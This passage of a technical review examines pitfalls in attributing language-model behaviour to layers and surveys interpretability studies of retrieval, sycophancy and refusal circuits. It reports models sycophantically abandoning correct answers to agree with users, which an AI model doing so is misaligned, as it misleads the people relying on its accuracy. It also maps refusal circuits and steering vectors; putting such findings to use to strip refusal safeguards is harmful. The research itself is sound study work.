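Each layer in the table has a third of the heads, so layer A's enrichment among the top three is 2. The adjustment can change the ranking of layers only when they contain different numbers of scored parts, because otherwise it multiplies every share by the same factor.

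Enrichment can also be high by chance when the counts are small. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for 156 parts in all. A layer that holds 3 of the top 13 parts has an enrichment of about 2.8, but if 13 parts were picked at random, about one layer on average would still hold three or more. Pooling heads with MLP blocks causes another problem when the behaviour runs mainly through MLP blocks, because each layer has only one MLP block and can add only one to the count, however large that block's score.

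Some researchers rescale layer scores so that they add up to one. *LAYA* (2025) does this after summing integrated gradients over the features of each layer's representation. Rescaling makes a faint effect look as sharply localised as a strong one, and it doesn't give meaningful shares when scores have opposite signs. The layer writes in the three-layer toy network score 2, 1 and −2 when indirect effects are counted, for a total of 1, so their "shares" are 200%, 100% and −200%. Taking absolute values first gives 40%, 20% and 40%, but hides the fact that layer 3 counteracts the other two.

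Learned scores may not be suitable for adding. Adding a constant to every Matryoshka score leaves the masks unchanged but shifts each layer's sum by the constant times the number of parts in that layer. If all layers have the same number of parts, their order stays the same, but the sign of a layer's total and its share of the whole are arbitrary. Arora, Acharya and colleagues also show that plain gradient descent keeps the sum of all the scores at exactly 0, so some layers usually end up with negative totals whether or not they work against the answer.

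### Collapsing tokens and prompts

Causal tracing produces a grid of scores, one for each token and layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) reduces this grid to one number per layer by taking the highest score across tokens. Taking the mean instead can rank the layers differently. Suppose that in a ten-token prompt, one layer scores 0.4 at one position and another scores 0.2 at five positions, with 0 everywhere else. The first layer has the higher maximum (0.4 against 0.2), but the second has the higher mean (0.1 against 0.04). Adding ten tokens that score 0 at both layers would halve the means and leave the maxima unchanged. But if the scores are noisy, maxima tend to rise with prompt length because there are more chances for a high score.

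The highest score can also come from different tokens at different layers. It might come from the last token of "The Eiffel Tower" in the early layers and the last token of the prompt in the later ones, so a curve of the maxima would combine two separate processes. Hase and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with scores from only the last token of the subject.

A high score at a position may not come from the word there, because attention mixes information between positions. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, illustrate this with two positions that add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the state at the first position and a quarter at the second, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

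Averaging over prompts can turn sharp peaks into a plateau. If ten prompts each score 0.8 at a different one of ten adjacent layers and 0 at the others, the mean is 0.08 at all ten layers. Ten prompts that each scored 0.08 at every layer would give the same curve. In GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, Hase and colleagues found that the scores for many individual facts peaked well outside the early layers where the average score was highest.

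Signed scores can also cancel between prompts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sums the attribution between pairs of small model parts over a whole dataset, then repeats the sum using the absolute value of the receiving part's activation. With the absolute value, a sender that makes positive activations more positive and negative ones more negative gets a positive score in both cases. But scores still cancel when a sender strengthens the receiver on some prompts and weakens it on others.

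A part that scores 5 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest has the same mean as a part that always scores 0.5, so the mean alone doesn't distinguish rare, strong effects from constant, weak ones. To separate them, the same paper also divides the mean by a measure of how much the sending part matters over the dataset, which gives roughly the strength per use.

When scores are expressed as a share of the lost logit difference, the mean of the shares can be far from the total restored divided by the total lost. Suppose corruption lowers the logit difference by 6 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a patch restores 3 and 0.3. The shares are 0.5 and 3, so their mean is 1.75, most of which comes from the prompt that corruption barely affected. Pooling the two prompts gives 3.3/6.1, or 0.54.

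### Why the whole residual state scores the same at every layer

For one family of methods, the total for a layer cannot vary. Dhamdhere and colleagues define the conductance of a hidden unit as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is equivalent to computing integrated gradients on the hidden layer itself. Let α run from 0 at the corrupted input to 1 at the clean one, let F be the output, and let hᵢ be the units of one layer. Then

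conductance(hᵢ) = ∫ (∂F/∂hᵢ) · (dhᵢ/dα) dα

Now add this up over all the units in the layer. By the chain rule, the terms inside the integral sum to dF/dα, the rate at which the output changes along the path. The total is therefore

Σᵢ conductance(hᵢ) = ∫ (dF/dα) dα = F(clean) − F(corrupted)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the layer, so the total is the same for every layer. This is the completeness property applied to each layer separately.

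The chain-rule step works only if every path from the input to the output passes through the units in the sum. In a network without skip connections, the neurons of any one layer satisfy this condition. In a transformer, the residual state satisfies it if the sum includes every dimension at every token position. The vector a layer adds to the residual stream does not satisfy it, because the stream also carries earlier information past the layer.

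In the toy network, where the clean stream has the values 2, 4 and 2, the different kinds of total are:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual state after the layer | 2 | 2 | 2 | Every entry equals the output change |
| Layer write, direct effect only | 2 | 2 | −2 | The row adds up to the output change |
| Layer write, all effects | 2 | 1 | −2 | No fixed sum |
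| Incoming stream that bypasses the layer | 0 | 1 | 4 | Adding the row above gives 2 at each layer |

The last two rows give one way to interpret a write's score. Half of the total effect passes through layer 2's write and half bypasses it. At layer 3, the incoming stream would contribute 4 and the write subtracts 2. Each score is a meaningful fraction of the effect at that depth, but the fractions are not shares of a single total.

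Patching the full residual state at every token position gives every layer a perfect score, whether or not the circuit has a special layer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe activations that are enough to restore a behaviour as a cross-section of the circuit, and the full state is a cross-section at every depth. The scores from patching tokens individually need not add up to the total, because the tokens can interact.

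A claim that a behaviour is "concentrated in the residual stream at layer 15" can therefore be true by construction, and equally true of layers 3 and 25. The split of credit between tokens, between directions in the stream, or between the layer's write and the stream that bypasses it can vary with depth. At the embedding, all the credit lies on the tokens that the researcher corrupted, because nothing else differs between the runs. After the last layer, all of it lies on the final position, because only that state produces the answer's logits. So the credit has to move between those positions, and the depth at which it moves is an empirical finding. Since the layer's total stays the same, the maximum of these scores over tokens would only measure how concentrated the credit is in one position.

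Absolute sums over the stream's dimensions do vary with depth, but they also depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the state changes by (2, 0) and the gradient is (1, 3). The products are 2 and 0, with an absolute sum of 2. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the same change and gradient give products of 4 and −2. The signed sum is still 2, but the absolute sum rises to 6, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

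Several things can make the signed total over the state vary when in theory it should not:

- The baseline differs between layers. *LAYA* uses a hidden state of zero. If one did this for the residual states of an ordinary transformer, each total would equal the clean output minus whatever the later layers produce from a zero state, which depends on the layer.
- The researcher averages the gradient at only a few points on the path, so the totals are approximate.
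- The method is not complete. Jantsch and colleagues note that their approximation of the attention softmax breaks completeness in exchange for more robust gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a simpler case, a measure that averages the gradients without multiplying by the change in the unit. In a network that turns 1 into −1, it gives the only unit in the final layer a score of +1.

Plotting the state's total score at each layer is a useful check on a method that should be complete. The line should be flat, and any peak is an error in the attribution.

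### Windows of adjacent layers

Restoring one layer's MLP output often has little effect, so causal tracing usually restores the outputs of several adjacent layers together and assigns the result to the middle layer. Meng and colleagues used windows of 10 layers in the work behind ROME, while Hase and colleagues used 5 by default. In GPT-J, a window of 10 covers more than a third of the layers.

A window's score is neither the sum nor the average of the single-layer scores. Two layers that restore the answer only when patched together have separate scores that add up to 0, but their window scores 1. If either layer is enough on its own, the separate scores add up to 2 and the window still scores 1. Zhang and Nanda found that windows produced more pronounced localisation than sums of single-layer effects, so patching a window can make a weak peak look stronger than it is. *Inside VLM Chart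 Reading* (2026), which patches windows of two and four layers in vision-language models reading bar charts, sensibly treats a larger window effect as accumulated recovery rather than as evidence that every layer in the window does the same job.

Restoring a window of layers also changes where the scores peak. Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects grow with the number of layers restored, but windows near the first and last layers are cut short. With a window of 10, the score for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This gives layer 5 an advantage over the four layers before it. As the researchers narrowed the window, clusters of peaks shifted from layer 5 towards layer 1, and from layer 24 towards layer 28.

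A third effect is smearing, in which a window spreads one layer's effect across the scores of neighbouring layers. Hase and colleagues call the tracing effects for a fact concentrated if no more than three layers besides the peak reach half of the peak's score, and 74 of their 652 facts met this test. But they used a window of 5. If a fact depended entirely on one layer in the middle of the model, all five windows containing that layer would get the same high score. Four layers besides the peak would then reach half of its score, and the fact would fail the test, so 74 is not a reliable count of the facts that depend on a few layers.

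The shape of the curve also depends on the type of corruption. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda reproduced the known peak around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but the peak was no longer clear when they replaced the subject with a similar one. Across window sizes, the peaks from noise were two to five times as high as those from replacement. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are illusory, and replacement gave the sharper pattern in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

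### Residual states that grow with depth

Comparisons between layers also depend on the length of the vectors. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) models each layer's contribution as an independent random vector of length 1. The cross terms average out to zero, so the sum of L contributions has a squared length of L on average and a length of about √L. After 64 layers, the residual stream has a length of about 8, and the next layer has to write a vector of similar length to overwrite it.

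Writes in real models are not independent. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the stream tends to grow unless writes systematically oppose it, and grows even faster when they point partly in the stream's direction. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an upper limit on the size of the final states that rises exponentially with depth, but this does not show how fast trained models approach that limit.

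If later layers write longer vectors, they tend to get larger direct scores, both positive and negative, even from writes unrelated to the answer. Sums of absolute scores then rise towards the end of the model. One correction is to divide the length of a write by the length of the stream, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) does for Llama 3.1 70B. In the random-vector example, a write of length 1 is as long as the stream after one layer but only an eighth as long after 64 layers.

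Relative size still doesn't measure causal effect. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested models in which each block reads a learned, weighted mix of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. The MLP blocks gave the most weight to the current source and less than half as much to the token embedding. Yet removing the embedding lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for removing the current source. These are not standard transformers, but the result is a reason not to infer a layer's importance from the size of what it supplies.

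Growth in the stream has the opposite effect on gradients. Because of layer normalisation, doubling the stream leaves the next block's input unchanged but halves the effect of a fixed small change to the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes size as having almost no effect in the forward pass but mattering in the backward pass. Comparing raw gradient sizes therefore favours layers where the stream has a small norm, while comparing raw activation sizes favours layers where the norm is large. Multiplying the gradient by the change in the activation largely cancels the two effects, which is a good reason to prefer that product.

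### When a layer total is informative

A total of part scores can localise behaviour to a layer if it covers everything the layer adds to the residual stream, or only the part at a token position or along a direction that the researcher chose in advance. To test the whole layer, the researcher can replace everything it adds in a single run. This is practical even where patching every neuron separately is not, since GPT-J needs only 28 such runs per prompt. Each run's result includes the interactions between the layer's heads and its MLP block, so comparing it with the sum of the part scores shows whether the sum can safely be used instead.

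Heimersheim and Nanda observe that most patching effects are roughly additive in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and make plots look too sharp. Summing or averaging part scores is therefore easier to justify when they are measured as logit differences than as probabilities.

A layer's high total also has to be compared with its totals for other behaviours. In GPT-2, the first MLP block strongly affects the output regardless of the task, and Zhang and Nanda set aside the high scores of the first three layers for this reason. Running the same procedure on unrelated prompts would show which layers always score highly.

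Finally, the layer should score highest on most individual prompts, not only on average, and should still score highest when the window is one layer wide. If it has the largest absolute sum but not the largest signed sum, as layer A does, the evidence supports intervening on one of its heads but gives little reason to intervene on the whole layer.

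## Evidence that behaviours run through few layers

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced indirect object identification, the name-prediction task described above, to a circuit in GPT-2 Small. They tested for causal effects by patching individual paths between components. Researchers have since applied this method to models hundreds of times larger.

Newer studies look for similar pathways behind looking up information, refusing requests and agreeing with mistaken users, and several find that only a few components matter. This is weaker than finding that only a few layers matter, because a dozen attention heads can be in a dozen different layers.

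### The middle layers in retrieval tasks

The best evidence about whole layers comes from tasks in which a model has to look something up in its prompt. For *Look Before You Leap* (2025), Variengien and Winsor built 15 datasets of such tasks in six domains, from question answering to coding. Each prompt contains a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about the city where the story is set. Within a dataset, every request makes sense with every context, so the researchers can combine them freely.

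They ran one prompt and replaced the residual state of its last token, after a chosen layer, with the state from another prompt. Suppose the state comes from a prompt that tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. The prompt that receives it tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The patched model could give any of three answers:

- "Bob", if the patch has no effect
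- "Valencia", if the patch overwrites the answer
- "Paris", if the model applies the transplanted question to the story about Bob.

The effect of a patch on Pythia-2.8b depended on the layer patched. Patches before layer 13 had no effect, and patches after layer 27 mostly overwrote the answer. With patches at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the transplanted question as accurately as it answers an ordinary prompt. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (normal accuracy), its score jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15.

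Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the unpatched model was more than 70% accurate. In 98 of these, patching the best layer gave the "Paris" kind of answer at least 70% of the probability a correct answer normally gets. In Llama 2 70b, the best layer was between 39 and 43 for every task, about halfway through the model. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state seems to represent the meaning of the question. The main exception was an abstract pattern-copying task in large models.

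This experiment tests the causal effect of the residual state, not of what any single layer writes to it, so it shows only the depth by which the question has reached the last token. Variengien and Winsor suspect that much of the interpretation of the question happens earlier, at the question's own tokens, and that attention then moves the result to the last token. The lookup that follows also spans more layers than the abrupt change suggests. Patches reliably overwrite the answer only from about layer 27, eleven layers after the transplanted question has its strongest effect.

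The same patch also gives some control over the model. Variengien and Winsor added distracting text to the stories, such as a Russian sentence placing the story in another city, repeated seven times. This lowered Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5%. Patching in the state from a trusted prompt that asked the same question raised it to 97.5%, and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points on prompts without that distractor. All the prompts asked for the city, so the test covers only one kind of request. The researchers had also chosen the layer with the same kind of patch they then used to intervene, so this is an easy case for finding a layer and then intervening there.

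The division between layers did not extend to individual components. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found attention heads that retrieve the city's name only when it is a particular city, such as "Cusco". For other cities, these heads contribute little directly to the answer. A behaviour can therefore use the same layers on every prompt but different heads.

### Few heads in many layers

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, shows the opposite pattern, with small sets of heads spread over many layers. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that retract a correct answer when the user replies "are you sure?". They trained linear probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it kept its answer.

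In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and a probe on the MLP outputs reached 97.3% around layer 10. Probes on individual attention heads were highly accurate for only a small subset of heads, mostly in the middle layers.

These results measure how well sycophancy can be decoded from each layer. The peak at layer 15 is weak evidence that sycophancy is localised there, because accuracy was already high in the early layers. The probes' task may also have been easy. In Genadi and colleagues' example pair of conversations, the text is identical until the model's second reply. Identical text produces identical internal states, so a probe could separate this pair only by using the reply, where an apology would reveal which conversation was which.

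A probe can find information that the model does not use, so Genadi and colleagues also steered the models along the directions the probes had learned. They then measured how often the models changed a correct first answer to an incorrect one after the challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
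| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Probes could decode the information in the residual stream and the MLP blocks, almost perfectly in Gemma-3, but steering along the same directions did not reduce sycophancy in that model. In Llama 3.2, steering along them did reduce sycophancy, but no more than steering along a random direction in the attention heads.

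Steering the selected heads worked better, which is evidence of control, though much stronger evidence in Llama 3.2 than in Gemma-3. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the dataset. If that is the size, retracted answers fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84 in Llama 3.2, but only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90 in Gemma-3. Gemma-3's accuracy after the challenge rose more clearly, from 42.6% to 53.6%, although this figure also counts wrong first answers that the model corrected.

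Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, located sycophancy heads in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The score of a head is the length of the difference between its average output when the user states a wrong answer and when the user states a right one:

score = ‖average output (user wrong) − average output (user right)‖

This comes close to testing whether a head writes the behaviour, but it measures only the length of the vector and not its direction, so a head can score highly by writing something that doesn't affect whether the model agrees. Differences in scale between layers also affect the scores. In Gemma-3-27B, heads in layer 0 wrote vectors about 100 times as long as those in other layers and dominated the ranking, so Pandey left that model out of the analysis of individual heads. In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, the scores correlated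 only moderately (0.41 to 0.61) with the effects of patching each head.

Pandey ranked the heads again by how their outputs differ between false and true statements, a contrast the paper calls lying. The number of heads on each list was the square root of the model's total, for example 15 of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B. Between 40% and 87% of the heads on one list were also on the other, with a median of 67%. (Whether this makes them one mechanism is a separate question.)

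The shared heads make up a tiny fraction of each model's heads but can span many layers. Qwen2.5-72B has 48 of them, or 0.9% of all its heads, and they lie between layers 50 and 79, the last 30 of the model's 80 layers. Although these heads are few and late in the model, their locations give little help in choosing a single layer.

Pandey also found that patching the shared heads restored 19% of the difference between clean and corrupted runs in Mistral-7B and 13% in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, while patching random heads restored at most 1%. The shared heads therefore have a causal effect, but patching them leaves most of the difference unexplained.

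The shared heads' effect also depends on the rest of the network. In Gemma-2-2B, setting the 13 shared heads to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, which suggests that they reduce it. But when Pandey ablated every attention head and restored only two of the shared ones, sycophancy rose to 58%, above the intact model's 32% on the same test. A head's effect in a heavily ablated model may therefore differ from its effect in the intact model.

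Pandey found more direct evidence for the late location by ablating 16 of Qwen2.5-72B's MLP blocks one at a time. Ablating any of the eight blocks before layer 50 changed the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing by at most 0.60, while ablating those in layers 62 and 78 changed it by 4.03 and 4.70. However, seven of the eight earlier ablations also changed what the shared heads wrote. The strongest direct effects come from late layers, but they depend on input from much of the model.

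### Tracing refusal and sycophancy in both directions

Researchers can start from a vector that controls a behaviour and trace the behaviour's pathway in both directions. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, did this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They constructed the vectors with existing methods and confirmed control by showing that changing the model's state along each one changed the model's behaviour. The refusal vector is at layer 15. One sycophancy vector, derived from the prompt, is also at layer 15, and a second, derived from the model's response, is at layer 20.

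The amount of a vector present in a residual state is a single number, their dot product, which they call the coordinate:

coordinate = vector · residual state

They disrupted the coordinate and used EAP-IG to find the upstream connections that rebuild it, which tests for causal effects on the coordinate rather than on the model's words. Downstream, they looked for the connections that carry the effect of steering to the generated words. They call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the effect on its own.

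| Circuit | Connections | Share of candidates | Effect recovered by the circuit alone | Effect lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, upstream | 699 | 0.3% | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Sycophancy (prompt vector), upstream, smaller | 3,403 | 1.3% | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Sycophancy (prompt vector), upstream, larger | 16,451 | 6.3% | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Sycophancy (response vector), upstream | 14,656 | 3.1% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
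| Refusal, downstream | 8,000 | 4.1% | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy (response vector), downstream | 2,998 | 4.3% | 91.6% | 99.7% |

Both behaviours depend on relatively few downstream connections. When the sycophancy vector could act only through its 2,998 connections, the average sycophancy score fell from 80.2 to 39.4, almost as far as with unrestricted steering (38.7). With a random circuit, the score was almost unchanged (79.7).

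Refusal and sycophancy differ upstream, where refusal needs 699 connections and sycophancy needs thousands. The exact ratio depends on the 85% threshold, since 3,403 connections recover 82% of the prompt vector's coordinate. But ablating those connections removes only 59.5% of the effect, so other connections can restore much of it.

For refusal, the coordinate itself is also close to sufficient. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated the 3,000 top-ranked upstream connections, then restored only the coordinate at layer 15. This restored 94.2% of the lost refusal signal, measured at the end of the prompt.

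The corresponding test for sycophancy gave a much weaker result. The researchers ran the model with an instruction to be sycophantic, but replaced parts of its layer 20 state with values from a run with the opposite instruction. Replacing only the response vector's coordinate removed 29.7% of the instruction's effect on which answer the model preferred. Replacing everything else in the state removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. The remaining effect probably persisted because the researchers replaced the state only at the response tokens, so later layers could still use information from the original prompt.

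The case for refusal has an important gap. The 699 connections rebuild a coordinate that the researchers had artificially removed, and they may not be the ones that produce it when a model reads a harmful request. For sycophancy, the researchers also compared ordinary runs with opposite instructions, and the circuit became far larger, with 200,000 connections recovering only 82.9% of the change in the coordinate. Nobody has shown that the refusal circuit would stay compact under the same test.

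When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced the effect of the natural instructions all the way to the output, ablating a circuit of 9,776 connections cut the sycophancy score from 82 to 20. Keeping only those connections gave a score of 27, so they were necessary but far from sufficient. It took 99,979 connections to bring the score to 75, close to the normal 81 on that set of questions.

These circuits have few connections but may still span many layers. The 699 upstream connections for refusal could touch every layer up to 15. The evidence that layer 15 is a useful dividing point comes from comparing two ways of searching for the refusal circuit. A search in two stages, before and after layer 15, needed 10,699 connections to recover 85.6% of the effect, while a single search from input to output needed 21,605 to recover 86.5%. This only compares splitting at layer 15 with not splitting at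 all, so layers 10 or 20 might work as well. The two-stage circuit also passes the whole residual state across layer 15, not just the coordinate.

### A compact representation without a compact route

The studies of refusal and sycophancy could not independently check what the vectors represent. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, avoided this problem by training models on a task with known rules. The model reads a sequence of moves and writes down the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The rules have two versions, Q8 and D8, named after two mathematical groups with eight elements each.

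At layer 12, the researchers edited the model's internal representation of the current hidden bit without changing the written text. If the model computes from this representation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Changing the next move also changed the result as the rules require, so the edit gave the model a state to compute from rather than simply pushing it towards an answer. This demonstrates control more strongly than most steering results do, and is good reason to call the representation a register, a place where the model stores a value and later reads it.

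The register uses very few of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions. Editing along one direction in Q8, or two in D8, had the full effect.

The same experiment shows that a probe's success is weak evidence that a model uses the information the probe reads. Shih and colleagues compared the main model, which was trained to write every state, with the original pretrained model and a version trained only on final answers. A probe read the current hidden bit with 100% accuracy in all three, because the token at that position gives that bit. Yet the edit changed the next step only in the main model.

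Probes were more informative about the next hidden bit, which the model has to compute. In Q8, probe accuracy was 96.5% in the main model and close to chance (50%) in the other two. But in D8, the other two reached about 75%, even though neither computed from the register. Probing for information that the model must compute is a better test, but it cannot replace an intervention.

To find the route from the register to the next state, Shih and colleagues ablated 38 candidate components in layers 12 to 27. Most were attention connections, each carrying information from one token position to another within a single layer. The researchers measured selectivity, which is how often the model follows the edited state minus how often it follows the original, counting only cases where the two lead to different answers.

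In Q8, one connection in layer 22 accounted for almost the whole effect. Ablating it lowered selectivity by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035, while ablating any other candidate lowered it by no more than 15%. Restoring the connection brought selectivity back to 0.595. Ablating a control connection, which carried the visible part of the state, made almost no difference. A second sample of data gave the same result.

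In D8, the same layer 22 connection was the strongest, but it removed only 24% of the effect. Four connections, in layers 19, 22, 23 and 25, together removed an average of 68.7% over ten samples. The researchers had used two of those samples to choose the connections, but the average over the other eight was still 68.4%.

Removing this route's four connections reduced selectivity more than removing each of 99.6% of 1,000 random sets of four, but at least one random set reduced it more. Nearly a third of the effect remained without these four connections.

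A value can therefore have a compact representation, held in a few directions, without a compact route, in which a few connections carry it to where the model uses it. Q8 has both, while D8 has only the compact representation. Editing layer 12 can change the stored value in either version, but blocking layer 22 disables the update only in Q8. Even in Q8, the layer where the value can be edited is ten layers before the one that carries its effect.

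The D8 route also shows why scores for separate parts can mislead. Shih and colleagues measured what each connection does alone and what it adds to the other three, averaging the results over the eight samples they had not used for selection.

| Connection | Selectivity removed when ablated alone | Extra selectivity removed when added to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
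| Layer 19, move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |

Ablating all four connections together reduces selectivity by 0.532, somewhat more than the 0.472 sum of their separate effects. Layer 23 has the smallest effect of the four when ablated alone. But when each connection is ablated after the other three, layer 23 has the second-largest effect, about twelve times that of layer 19. Ablating only the three layers with the largest separate effects would therefore leave out layer 23.

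## Whether the components found belong to one behaviour

If ablating components destroys a behaviour, the model needs those components for it. But the model may also need them for everything else it does, in which case finding them doesn't provide a way to change that behaviour alone. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

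They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic (such as evaluating "true and (false or true)"), IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC. They ran both EAP-IG and RelP on 1,000 examples of each task, scoring components (234 to 1,188 per model) and, separately, single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

### Reuse, necessity and the specificity gap

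For each example, Li and Subramani kept the top-scoring 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of every part that appears in at least half of the example circuits. They then ablated the task circuit by setting its outputs to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their three measures are:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task circuit

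necessity = (accuracy after ablating a random control set − accuracy after ablating the task circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

The control set comes from outside the circuit and matches its size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. The control is needed because removing any large set of components does some damage.

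Suppose a model solves 90% of addition problems. Ablating the addition circuit lowers this to 30%, and ablating a control set lowers it to 80%. Necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or 0.56, so the circuit matters for addition. Suppose also that ablating each of the circuits for the other five tasks in turn lowers addition accuracy by 50, 55, 60, 60 and 65 points, an average of 58. Ablating the addition circuit lowers it by 60 points, so the specificity gap is only 2. Ablating the circuit for almost any other task would therefore impair addition about as much.

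The real results, with the median for reuse and means for the other two measures, were:

| Circuit | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits recur from one example to the next but are hardly specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific but hardly recur. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros. RelP's gap of 5.4 points for components comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points, compared with between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three models.

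A gap near zero can arise because removing any of the circuits ruins performance on the task, or because removing any of them does little damage. Both may have happened here. With EAP-IG, an example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains at least 20 of the 26 MLP blocks on average, and a model with so few blocks left would probably fail at any task. There are also too few blocks outside such a circuit to build a matched control, so the necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads. With RelP, ablating the component circuits did little more damage than ablating the controls.

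A second experiment gives firmer evidence. Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks, kept only the components that appeared in every example's circuit, and separated those the two tasks shared from those exclusive to one. Ablating the shared components caused the largest fall in accuracy on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive ones usually hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. But ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So components can be fairly specific to a task, but in these models they usually weren't.

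### Why MLP blocks dominate

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, each with 24 attention heads and one MLP block, so MLP blocks are 4% of its components. Yet the addition circuit that EAP-IG finds in this model contains all 28 MLP blocks, and they make up about half of the circuit. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits.

Part of the reason is that an MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B gets one score for all 8,192 of its neurons, whereas an attention block gets 24 scores, one for each head. Li and Subramani also suggest that MLP blocks do general-purpose work, such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a form that later layers can use. Since networks represent more features than they have dimensions, two tasks can also use different features of the same block.

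Any two circuits that each include nearly every MLP block will overlap. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. In the Gemma models, the index ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for pairs of tasks. But two random sets of 22 blocks out of 26 would have an index of about 0.73, so most of that overlap is not evidence of how the tasks are related.

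In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the three heads, in layer 4, sent 76% of its attention to the marker that opens every text, which suggests that it does little that is specific to any task. A head in layer 15 attended to whatever the task was about, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI, so it seems to do the same useful work on every task.

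The dominance of MLP blocks also affects where circuits appear to lie. Li and Subramani found most of the circuits' components in the later layers, although EAP-IG picked more early components than RelP did. When they kept only the top 1% of components instead of the top 10%, the EAP-IG circuits shifted towards the early and middle layers in every model, except for addition in the Gemma models. In Gemma, the larger circuits spread almost evenly over depth because they include nearly all the MLP blocks, and each layer has one.

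Li and Subramani did not ablate whole layers, so any conclusion about layers is an inference. A layer contains all of its heads and an MLP block that most tasks' circuits are likely to include. Ablating the layer removes the heads as well as the block, so we should expect the layer to be no more specific to a behaviour than the block is. This matters most for interventions that remove or retrain a whole layer. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that change particular directions in the activations, because a direction can be more specific than the component that writes it.

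### What shared components mean

Researchers used to welcome overlap between circuits, because a model that reuses its parts would be easier to understand. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with a task in which GPT-2 Medium names the colour of an object. Of the 32 attention heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. In each task, some heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy an answer from the prompt. The main difference is how the model picks what to copy. In IOI, "inhibition" heads direct the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task other heads direct them towards the right object.

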